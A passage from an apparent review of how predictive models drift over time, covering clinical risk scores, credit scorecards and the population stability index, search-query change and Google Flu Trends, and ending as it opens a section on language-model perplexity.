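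Calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital but not for kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the outcomes were defined. They identified kidney injury from standard criteria that rely on laboratory values, but they identified sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and coding habits change. To test other explanations, they shrank the kidney injury dataset and made the condition rarer in it, but neither change produced the same drift.

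Two choices made this test easier than real use. The researchers evaluated predictions at the end of each stay, when the record is most complete. They also excluded the specialist hospital's records from before 2017, because staff there had since become better at recognizing delirium and the older labels were unreliable. Excluding those records was sensible, but it removed a large change in the data from the study. The work came largely from Dedalus HealthCare, a company that sells hospital software.

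Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's chance of needing an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, and the health service calculates it every month for almost the entire population. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a version on data up to May 2014 and, without retraining it, applied it to new records from across Scotland on five dates between May 2015 and May 2017. They found no statistically significant decline in performance.

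The model stayed accurate only when it had up-to-date records. When Liley and colleagues kept each person's original score instead of recalculating it, ranking and calibration gradually worsened because people's health had changed. A frozen model can therefore remain useful for years if its scores are recalculated from current records, even though each individual prediction goes out of date.

Doctors used the same version of SPARRA from 2013 to 2023. On data from 2016 to 2018, it had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.799 for its planned replacement. Of the 50,000 people whom each version ranked as most at risk, about 4,000 more in the replacement's group went on to have an emergency admission or die. Some of the improvement came from better methods, so not all of it was due to the old model's age.

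In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each year of intensive-care admissions in Hong Kong from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881.

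This comparison measured how well the models ranked patients by risk of death, but not whether the predicted risks were accurate. Hong Kong hospitals have used an established score called APACHE IV since 2007. It still ranked patients well on the study's records, with an AUROC of 0.875, even though earlier research had found that it overestimated deaths there between 2008 and 2018.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured the ranking and calibration of a score that estimates whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year. The score uses 14 answers from a US survey of high-school students, on subjects such as bullying, sleep and alcohol. They built it on the 2015 survey and left it unchanged. In the four surveys from 2017 to 2023, its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but its average predicted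 risk was too high in three of them. In 2017, students reported 17.5% fewer attempts than predicted.

Ma and colleagues then separated changes in the students' answers (covariate shift) from changes in the risk that went with those answers (concept drift). By 2023, the change in answers alone would have raised the average risk by 1.9 percentage points. But for the same answers, students had become less likely to report an attempt, which offset 1.0 point of that increase.

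### Why some models last longer

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Three of Kopanitsa's four systems would look stable if judged only by AUROC in the first six months, while the German sepsis model and the American suicide score would look unreliable if judged only by calibration. However, the AUROC of Kopanitsa's Systems A, B and D later fell substantially, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement.

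The models that lasted mostly used consistently collected information. The Scottish model relies on age, past hospital visits and prescriptions, all from national databases. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had kept the same meaning in all five surveys. The Hong Kong models use measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care, and the most influential were age, level of consciousness and urine output. Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, by contrast, depended on what staff and laboratories had entered by the time of each prediction.

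Studies of old records can also miss problems that arise in live use. Archives include laboratory results that arrived late, so unless researchers reconstruct what was available at the time, they test the model with information it would not have had. Performance does not always drop much in live use, though. In earlier work on the German models, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.942 in live use, compared with 0.948 on old records.

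Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One was a model from Ontario for predicting readmission, which Vanderbilt had calibrated to its own patients. It stayed well calibrated from January 2018 to March 2022, though it may have drifted toward overestimating risk in the last year.

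The other model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide in that time. In February 2021, this suddenly fell to one in 136, because the hospital had changed the deployment distribution by starting to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the kinds of patients it had originally covered, the figure was still one in 22.

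On this evidence, a model's age is a poor guide to its accuracy. A change in how staff record information, how doctors order tests or which patients the model covers can reduce accuracy more in a month than several years without such changes.

### COVID-19

The pandemic changed many of these things at once, but its effects on clinical models were uneven. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, as described earlier. Pooling data over a long period can hide a brief shift. In Toronto, the detector found no shift when it compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

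*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows a longer disturbance. The frozen triage model performed well on average from 2018 to 2023, but its performance worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022. There was no such decline at the German hospitals. Alerts at the community hospital were already increasing before the pandemic, and the specialist hospital's sepsis model missed fewer cases during it. The Scottish and Hong Kong data end before 2020, so they don't show whether those models would have remained stable during a pandemic.

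### Recalibrating and retraining

When a model still ranks patients well but predicts the wrong average risk, a small correction may be enough. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of updating their 2015 score with not updating it. The first, recalibrating the intercept, changes one number, which shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale and preserves the ranking. The second also adjusts the calibration slope, which makes all the predictions more or less extreme. The third, refitting, re-estimates the weight of every answer from new data.

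Refitting the score on 250 new students lowered its AUROC by about 0.04. A sample of that size typically included only 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide, too few to estimate so many weights. In all 50 repetitions for each survey, recalibrating the intercept gave better results than refitting. With 2,000 new students, adjusting the intercept brought calibration within the researchers' target range in at least 92% of repetitions. With 1,000, adjusting both the intercept and the slope reached that range less often in every survey than adjusting the intercept alone. In 2021, when the original score was already well calibrated, updating it with small samples mainly added random error.

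Newer training data did not reliably help either. A model built on the 2021 survey overestimated risk in 2023 by about as much as the 2015 model did.

Recalibration can't restore information that a model has lost, so a bigger change in the data may require retraining. In a simulation on the Toronto records, updating the model whenever the detector found a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it frozen during the pandemic. The article reports an AUROC improvement of 0.44 over the frozen model, which is implausibly large, though the direction of the result is more credible. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the frozen one would have been only slightly better than guessing.

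In Toronto, more data sometimes made the model worse. Updating it on longer periods of data made it overfit, which means it learned accidental details of its training data, and lose things it had learned earlier. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But when the researchers adapted the model using more and more data from community hospitals, it became steadily worse at academic ones.

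### Whether shift is the rule in medicine

Kopanitsa quotes a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, as calling dataset shift in medicine "the rule rather than the exception". This is well supported as a claim about the data. Patient records grew longer at both German hospitals, students' answers changed in every later survey, and doctors in Toronto changed which tests they ordered.

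It is much less accurate about how well models rank patients. Besides the stable models described above, Ma and colleagues cite a study by Simon and colleagues of suicide-risk models covering about 13.1 million later visits. Both ranking and calibration stayed stable, and rebuilding the models every year gave no consistent advantage. Calibration seems to drift more often than ranking. It worsened in all four of Kopanitsa's systems and was inaccurate in three of the four later school surveys, but it stayed stable for the German kidney models.

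The answer also depends on how much change counts as a shift. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag say a prediction task has shifted if a model trained on older data is no longer the best available. A model can fail this test and still be good enough to use, as the Hong Kong model trained on 2008 data probably was. They also search for subgroups of patients in which a shift has occurred. The Toronto results show why this is useful, since the decline there was much larger for some diagnoses than for others.

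The models in these studies were not a random sample of those in clinical use. Kopanitsa required enough operational data for long-term monitoring, and Ma and colleagues needed survey questions that had stayed the same for eight years. The studies show that some models decline rapidly and others stay stable for a long time, but they can't establish what proportion of deployed medical models are in decline.

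## Drift in credit scoring

A lender may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. In the meantime, lenders check whether new applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build their models. Many use scorecards, the type of model that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues describe in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (2023). A scorecard assigns a score to each of an applicant's attributes, such as income or number of credit cards, adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability of default, which usually means missing three payments within a year. This probability often determines the interest rate as well as the decision to lend, so a lender can lose money on a model that ranks applicants correctly but misstates their risk.

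### The population stability index

The credit industry's usual measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a variable, such as income or the score itself, into bins and compares the share of people in each bin when the model was built with the share now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where the sum runs over all the bins. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

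Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants had low incomes when it built its model, 30% had middle incomes and 20% had high incomes. Now the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The low-income group adds −0.20 × ln(0.30/0.50), or 0.10, to the population stability index (PSI). The middle-income group adds nothing, and the high-income group adds 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.14. The PSI is about 0.24.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The example therefore counts as a small change, even though the share of high-income applicants has doubled. The Bank of Russia has made the convention a rule and treats values above 0.25 as unacceptable, according to *The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025).

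Statisticians object that these thresholds don't account for sample size. Two random samples from the same population always differ a little, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu explain in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) that, when the population is unchanged, the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes and the degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of bins. With ten bins and 200 people in each sample, the PSI averages 0.09 and exceeds 0.17 in 5% of comparisons. With 10,000 people in each, the 5% cutoff falls to 0.003.

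A small lender that investigated every population stability index (PSI) above 0.1 would get a false alarm in about a third of comparisons between samples of 200 people. A large lender comparing samples of 10,000 could get a PSI of 0.05, which is very unlikely to arise by chance, and still conclude that nothing had changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) makes the same criticism: fixed thresholds indicate a need for new models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

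Replacing the thresholds with a significance test creates a different problem, because in large samples the test can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank with 100,000 customers in each sample, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of stability, with a p-value of 0.15%, but no bank would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. They suggest also reporting how much the two distributions overlap, calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adding these up. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance, and in the income example it is 80%.

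The PSI is also sensitive to changes in small bins. A rise in a bin's share from 50% to 54% adds 0.003 to the PSI, but a rise from 0.1% to 4.1% adds 0.15. If a bin is empty in one of the samples, the PSI is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the population stability index (PSI) measures only how much the applicants have changed, which is a poor guide to whether the model needs to change. Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, illustrate this with an invented portfolio of 3,300 borrowers in six groups. When one group grows from 1,000 to about 6,000 borrowers, the PSI is 0.75, but a scorecard fitted to the new data has almost the same weights as the old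 one. When the groups barely change in size but the default rate in one rises from 5% to 33%, the PSI is only 0.005, yet refitting cuts the weight of one attribute from 2.25 to 0.23. They deliberately chose unbalanced data and a poorly specified model, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in real portfolios.

### Eleven years of Lending Club loans

Lending Club, a US company that arranged personal loans online, has released data on more than a decade of its loans. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and applied it unchanged to each later year up to 2018. The data cover 1.37 million loans. The monitored features are loan amount, interest rate, income, debt relative to income, credit score and revolving balance. The PSI values below compare each year with 2008.

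| Year | Loans | Default rate | PSI of features | PSI of model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4,716 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| 2011 | 21,721 | 15% | 1.40 | 0.243 |
| 2013 | 134,807 | 16% | 1.89 | 1.029 |
| 2015 | 376,905 | 20% | 1.44 | 0.615 |
| 2018 | 63,539 | 25% | 1.96 | 0.759 |

After one year, the features had already shifted by twice the customary limit of 0.25, while the scores had hardly changed. This can happen because a score is a weighted combination of features. A large change in a feature with little weight barely affects the score, and changes in two important features can cancel out. A lender that monitored only the scores would have seen no problem until 2011 or 2012.

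The drift was also uneven. The PSI of the scores peaked in 2013, fell for two years and then rose again, so by this measure the applicants of 2015 resembled those of 2008 more than the applicants of 2013 did. Extrapolating the average yearly drift from 2008 to 2013 would have badly overpredicted the drift over the next five years.

These figures are probably higher than a typical bank would see. The reference year fell in the financial crisis, when Lending Club was a young company making fewer than 6,000 loans a year. Much of the later change reflects its growth into a mass-market lender. The interest rate, one of the features, also depended on the company's pricing. Solozobov describes the exercise as a stress test, since lenders normally update their models. In a companion study of online payment fraud, which covered only 182 days, the PSI of the features stayed below 0.07.

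The PSI values say nothing about how accurate the 2008 model remained. For that, someone has to compare its predictions with what borrowers did.

### Why input monitoring misses concept drift

Solozobov also altered the Lending Club data to find out which changes a monitor can detect without data on who defaulted. The monitors tracked the PSI of the features, the PSI of the scores and two measures of how confident the model's predictions were. Adding random noise to incomes and two other features raised the PSI of the 2013 scores from 1.03 to 1.21. In another experiment, Solozobov left the features unchanged but reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onward, and every monitor gave the same reading in every year as on the unaltered data.

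The experiment could not have had a different result. A monitor that receives only inputs calculates some statistic T(X) from them. The model's scores add no information, because a frozen model calculates them from the same inputs. If the distribution of inputs P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), even if P(Y|X), the probability of default for a given application, changes. This is mathematically true of any statistic, so the experiment confirms only that the software has no access to the outcomes. The two identical loan applications described earlier are an example.

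Solozobov suggests that lenders could run several models and watch for growing disagreement among them. This may help when concept drift comes with a change in the inputs. But if all the models are frozen, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it can't reveal pure concept drift. Detecting that requires data on outcomes, which Solozobov says takes 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer lending, although early missed payments can give a partial warning.

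Concept drift in lending often comes with a change in the inputs. A recession, for example, lowers incomes and raises the risk of default at a given income. A monitor of the inputs may detect the fall in incomes, but it would detect only that, and the size of the fall doesn't show how inaccurate the predicted risks have become.

### An audit that found little change in ranking

Once the outcomes are known, a researcher can test a model directly. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) did this with Lending Club data in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*. They trained three kinds of model on about 135,000 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,000 loans from 2016. They set their thresholds for a meaningful change before interpreting any results.

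The models ranked borrowers as well on loans from 2016 as on loans from 2013. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and from 0.62 to 0.66 on 2016 loans. Shoeibi and colleagues also trained new models on 2016 data to measure how much being three years out of date had hurt the old ones. On the same test loans, the new models' AUROCs were only 0.008 to 0.016 higher.

The predicted risks were much less accurate. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the 2013 models' predictions for 2016 were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the intercept removed between 64% and 93% of this error, so most of it was in the overall level of risk, as with the American suicide score described earlier. A lender could not have made that exact recalibration in 2016, because Shoeibi and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes of the 2016 loans.

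It is unclear how much of the rise in defaults was real. The data include only loans that had been repaid or had defaulted. If many sound loans from 2016 were still running when the data were collected, their absence would make the default rate look too high. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check for this because the release doesn't include the loan terms or the collection date. The same problem may affect the later default rates in Solozobov's series.

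The audit is better at ruling out large changes than small ones. To test its sensitivity, Shoeibi and colleagues artificially changed the relationship between features and outcomes. The effect was clear only at the strongest setting, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for one of the three kinds of model. The original models were also fairly weak, with AUROCs near 0.65, and a subtle change in a weak relationship is hard to detect.

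### Mortgages in the financial crisis

The US mortgage crisis was a harder test. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes records of how borrowers repay them. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) used these records to predict, one year into each loan, whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the following two years. Borrowers did so on 1.3% of loans made in 2004, 9.8% of those made in 2007 and 0.4% of those made in 2010.

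Tan trained a model on loans made up to 2005 and tested it on crisis loans from 2007 to 2009. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and summaries of the first year's payments. The model's AUROC was 0.857 on the crisis loans, compared with 0.885 for a version trained and tested on random samples from the whole period. Part of this 0.028 gap may arise because the crisis loans were harder to rank, so it is only a rough estimate of how much the shift lowered the AUROC.

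That is a small loss given how much the default rate changed. According to Tan's figures, a lender that used the model to turn away the riskiest fifth of the crisis loans would have avoided 71% of the defaults. The danger was underestimating the overall default rate. A lender that expected 2007 loans to perform like 2004 loans would have prepared for 13 defaults per 1,000 loans and had 98. Tan measured only how well the model ranked loans by risk, so the study doesn't show how far off the model's predicted probabilities were.

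Tan tried to remedy this by adding two measures of the economy to the inputs, the unemployment rate and the change in house prices. When training and test loans came from the same years, the extra inputs raised the AUROC by 0.017, but on the crisis loans they lowered it by 0.002. In the training data, unemployment had stayed between 4.4% and 5.6% and house prices had risen. In the crisis, unemployment reached 10% and prices fell by as much as 13% in a year. The inputs that helped most when the loans came from the same years therefore moved the crisis loans further outside the training distribution, and the model, a collection of decision trees, had learned cut-off points only for boom conditions.

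The same two series helped when Tan instead used them to adjust how heavily the model weighed past payment problems and how quickly it discounted them. This raised the AUROC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021. The gain was 0.006 to 0.013 in a repeat of the test on mortgages bought by Freddie Mac, a similar company. Using the calendar date instead of the economic data lowered the AUROC on the Fannie Mae loans by at least 0.021. The model had learned a trend during the boom and extended it into years when risk peaked and then fell.

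### Credit scores during the pandemic

US lenders often use a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' payment records, as an input to their own models. The meaning of these scores began to change in 2020, when relief programs allowed many borrowers to suspend payments (forbearance). Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who suspended mortgage payments and 7 points for other mortgage borrowers. Credit reports treated the homeowners who suspended payments as if they were still paying, so a record without missed payments was weaker evidence that a borrower could pay.

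Economists disagree about how much of the overall rise in scores forbearance explains. An analysis by the Federal Reserve (2021) attributes the rise largely to forbearance and finds that the improvement was concentrated among people with the lowest scores. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, argue that scores rose mainly because people were using less of their credit card limits. The cause matters to lenders because someone who pays down a card balance may have become less likely to default, in which case the higher score is correct. When a score is higher because missed payments don't appear in the record, the increase doesn't reflect a lower risk of default, which is concept drift.

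Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, examined changes in the "subprime" category, which they define as scores below 620, using a nationally representative 5% sample of Americans with credit histories. During the pandemic, the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18%. By the third quarter of 2023, borrowers with subprime scores were at least 30 days behind on 15.2% of their car loan debt, up from about 12% at the end of 2019.

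To find out how much of this was due to changes in who counted as subprime, Driscoll and colleagues repeated the calculation with each borrower's score fixed at its value from the end of 2019. This gave 2023 subprime delinquency rates of 10.4% for car loans and 9.5% for credit cards, compared with an actual credit card rate of 15.4%. The rate for all borrowers was 3.5% for both kinds of loan under either calculation, because fixing the scores changed only how borrowers were grouped. Many of the safer subprime borrowers had moved into higher categories, and those who remained were riskier on average. A lender that assumed a subprime borrower in 2023 carried the same risk as one in 2019 would have set its prices too low.

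The comparison probably overstates the effect. A score from 2019 reflects a borrower's situation in 2023 less accurately than a recent score does, so a group selected by old scores will include people who have since recovered and miss others who have got into difficulty. That would lower the group's delinquency rate even if the meaning of the scores had not changed. Driscoll and colleagues caution that the 10.4% is not the "true" subprime rate, partly because their method ignores borrowers whose scores would have fallen.

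The scores may still have ranked borrowers roughly correctly. *Credit Bureau scores in period of uncertainty*, by Anyona and Poucin, reports that credit-bureau models remained "highly predictive" through the 2020 crisis in several countries, although average risk may have changed. This is weaker evidence than the Lending Club audit because Anyona and Poucin worked for Creditinfo, which sells such scores, and their summary gives no accuracy figures.

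Tan also ran tests on mortgages made during the pandemic. US unemployment reached 14.8%, well above its peak in the financial crisis, yet only 0.68% of the Fannie Mae loans made in 2020 and 1.00% of those made in 2021 defaulted. The rate for the training loans, made in 2015 and 2016, was between 0.83% and 0.89%. Forbearance changed how lenders recorded missed payments, so these default rates may not be directly comparable, but a model that predicted 2008-level defaults from high unemployment would have greatly overestimated the risk.

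## Drift in search queries and search-based prediction

Search engines get feedback much sooner than lenders do, because they can record within seconds which result a user clicked. Their inputs also change quickly. Engineers have measured this change by how many queries are new, how fast the popular ones change, and how well a ranking system works on later queries.

### The 15% of searches that are new

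Google's *Our approach to Search* states that 15% of each day's searches are ones the company has not seen before. In 2007 Google put the share at 20 to 25%. Schwartz's *That 25% New Queries Figure?* quotes the company as calling that a ballpark number, and quotes Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, who thought it was about right if "seen before" meant seen in the past month or so. The figure became 15% in 2013, and Google repeated it in 2017, 2018 and 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that John Mueller of Google gave the same figure more recently at an event in New York, where he also discussed the effect of AI on new queries.

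The figure counts new strings of text, which don't necessarily express new needs or contain new words. Someone may be the first person to type "lisbon flights cheap march", but many others have wanted the same thing. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) report in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* that one research team, using data from the French search engine Qwant, found many queries that differed only in spelling or word order.

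The share of searches that are new has stayed level even though Google's records have grown. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* puts the annual total at 1.2 trillion in 2012 and more than 5 trillion in 2025. If 15% were new in both years, new searches rose from about 500 million to 2 billion a day.

The share is a missing mass, the quantity that Good-Turing estimates, and it falls very slowly when most distinct queries are rare. If the number of distinct queries on record grows as the 0.9 power of the number of searches, quadrupling the number of searches multiplies the distinct queries by about 3.5 and lowers the share of new searches only from 15% to 13%. News, new products and new users could easily offset that decline. If Google compares each day with a fixed window, such as the month that Cutts mentioned, old queries also count as new again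 once they drop out of the window. As in the emergency department example, a steady supply of new inputs is therefore weak evidence about drift.

### How fast popular queries change

Lin and Mishne (2012), in *A Study of "Churn" in Tweets and Real-Time Search Queries (Extended Version)*, used every search on Twitter's website in October 2011 to calculate what share of each day's most frequent queries had dropped out of the top ranks by the next day. For comparison, they did the same with a sample of web searches that AOL released in 2006.

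| Share that dropped out by the next day | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter queries | 81% | 82% | 64% |
| Twitter queries, without clicks on trending topics | 44% | 38% | 32% |
| Single words in those queries, without such clicks | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| AOL web queries | 11% | 21% | 37% |

Twitter caused much of the turnover. It displayed a list of trending topics, and clicking on one ran a search for it, so searches for a topic collapsed when it left the list. Even without those clicks, the ten most common queries changed four times as fast on Twitter as on AOL. The comparison is less reliable for less common queries. Many of them have similar, low counts in the small AOL sample, so chance alone would move some in and out of the top 1,000.

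Most of this turnover came from familiar queries changing in popularity. With trending clicks excluded, about a third of the top 1,000 queries dropped out each day, but only 3% of a day's top 1,000 had not been searched at all the day before. For single words, the figure was 0.5%. The distribution of queries therefore changed a lot from one day to the next but stayed mostly within the previous day's support.

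Twitter queries could change abruptly within a day. When Steve Jobs died, his name alone briefly made up 15% of all queries, and related queries rose and faded at different speeds. Lin and Mishne concluded that a search engine like Twitter's has to update its word counts at least every five minutes. *Fast Data in the Era of Big Data* (2012), which describes the system Twitter built to suggest related queries, reaches a similar conclusion from the finding that 17% of the top 1,000 search words changed every hour.

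But when Lin and Mishne compared each day with October 1, most of their measures of distance dipped about a week later, because people search for similar things on the same day of the week. If a model were trained on a single Saturday, queries from the following Saturday would therefore be closer to its training data than queries from the Wednesday in between. The hourly data also had a strong daily cycle.

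More recent public data measure how concentrated searches are, but not how fast they change. Tech.co's *Study* reports that the firms SparkToro and Datos analyzed 332 million Google queries from January 2023 to September 2024 and found that 148 search terms made up 15% of the total. The data contained only about 320,000 distinct terms, or one for every thousand searches. If 15% of searches are new, there should be far more distinct terms, so the analysis probably left out most rare queries and overstated the share of the common ones.

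### Queries since AI answers appeared

Google introduced AI Mode, a conversational form of search, in the United States in May 2025. A year later, it had more than a billion monthly users worldwide and its queries had more than doubled every quarter, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026). Search Engine Journal reports that, according to Google, people also now ask longer, more detailed and more complex questions. Some of the subjects are new too. Think with Google notes a rise in 2025 in searches that begin with "can AI".

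A shift toward longer queries is plausible, since people get better answers from a system that responds in sentences when they explain what they want. The size of the shift is harder to establish because the evidence comes mainly from Google, which is promoting AI Mode, and people may ask their long questions there while still typing the same short queries into the ordinary search box. Gadget Hacks also points out that Google's earnings remarks don't specify whether a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a separate query, so query counts from 2026 and 2019 may not be comparable.

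Longer questions also don't necessarily reach the older parts of the system. Google's AI can split a complex question into several simpler searches. The language model then receives inputs from a new distribution, while the ranking system may still receive short queries much like the old ones, some of them now written by software.

### Testing search systems on later months

LongEval, an annual evaluation held at the European conference CLEF since 2023, tests how search systems perform on later data. Research teams build systems using queries and documents from one period, then run them on snapshots from later periods. The organizers infer from users' clicks which documents were relevant. They score each system by nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

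| Edition | Type of search | Periods compared | Change in nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Web | June and September 2022 | Average up 4% |
| 2024 | Web | June and August 2023 | Average down 25% |
| 2025 | Web | March and August 2023 | Best system in March down 33% |
| 2025 | Scholarly | Late 2024 and January 2025 | Nearly all systems up |
| 2026 | Scholarly | March–May and September–November 2025 | Standard baseline down 48% |

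These changes don't correspond to the length of the gap. In the first edition, scores rose slightly more after three months than after one, which *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) calls surprising. *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the second edition, all the systems got worse between June and August 2023, by 17% to 32%. When very different systems all decline together, the most likely reason is that the later test was harder.

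The 2026 baseline supports this reading. It uses BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by how often they contain the words of the query. BM25 learns nothing from past clicks, so it has no training to go out of date, yet its score fell from 0.270 to 0.140 in six months (Wu and Yang, 2026, *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*). Growth in the collection may explain part of the fall. Wu and Yang found that the relevant documents for all 100 of their training queries dated from before March 2025, so any document published later was a wrong answer that could rank above the right ones.

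*Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) says it is unclear how to judge a change in a system's score when the difficulty of the test also changes. One solution is to compare each system with BM25 on the same snapshot, as Cancellieri and colleagues did for the 2025 web data. One simple system moved a document up the results if users had clicked on it for the same query in the training months. It scored 0.529 in March 2023, against 0.282 for BM25. By August the scores were 0.374 and 0.254, so its advantage had halved in five months. This is better evidence of aging than the raw scores, because both systems were tested on the same queries and documents. The old clicks were still useful in August, when the system came second of more than 40.

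The order of the systems changed much less than their scores. In 2024, the correlation between the June and August rankings was 0.98. In 2025, the web rankings for March and August had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The figure for scholarly search was only 0.50. The 2023 edition reported a correlation of about 0.7 over three months, but this was probably lowered by twelve of the 73 systems, which had no valid score for September and were all placed last in the published ranking. For web search, at least, a company that chose the best system in one month would usually have still had one of the best several months later.

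Wu and Yang reduced the decline by including publication dates in the ranking. Their best system's score fell by 37% over the six months in which BM25's fell by 48%. However, in their development tests, adding a similar date adjustment to a good system cut its score from 0.330 to 0.009, because recent but barely relevant papers filled the top of the list.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of 45 search terms to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures with a delay of about two weeks, so an accurate estimate from searches would have given an earlier warning.

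The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it that year. *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, found that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 the system predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC reported.

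The cause of the errors is disputed. A common explanation was that alarming news coverage in the 2012–13 season led healthy people to search for flu. The *Science* article accepts that this may have contributed but argues that it can't explain two years of errors, especially as the model had handled earlier flu scares. It gives more weight to changes in Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms and outsiders had to guess them.

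On either explanation, the failure was concept drift, since the same volume of searches came to correspond to less flu. But part of the problem was there from the start, because Google had picked the original terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance, and others only because they are also seasonal. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which peak in winter as flu does. A model that partly detects winter will fail when flu arrives in another season, as it did in 2009, even if people's search habits haven't changed.

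Recent official data would have prevented much of Google Flu Trends' error. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures and the usual seasonal pattern had an average error 36% lower than Google's. A model that combined those figures with Google's estimates, and corrected for Google's recent mistakes, had an average error 52% lower than Google's. The correction worked because one week's error helped to predict the next. The combined model's error was also about 25% lower than that of the CDC projection alone, so the searches still contained useful information about flu after the original formula had stopped working.

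## Drift in language and in what people ask of language models

A search query is usually a few words long, but a language model may receive a contract, a long conversation or the output of another program, so its inputs can drift in more ways. Words and facts change as new people and events enter the news, and tasks change as people find new uses for the model. The form of the input also changes when long documents, search results and text by other models replace short typed questions. Researchers have measured changes in words and facts much more carefully than changes in tasks or form.

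### Early measurements

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well it predicts text, depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(word | preceding words)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words.

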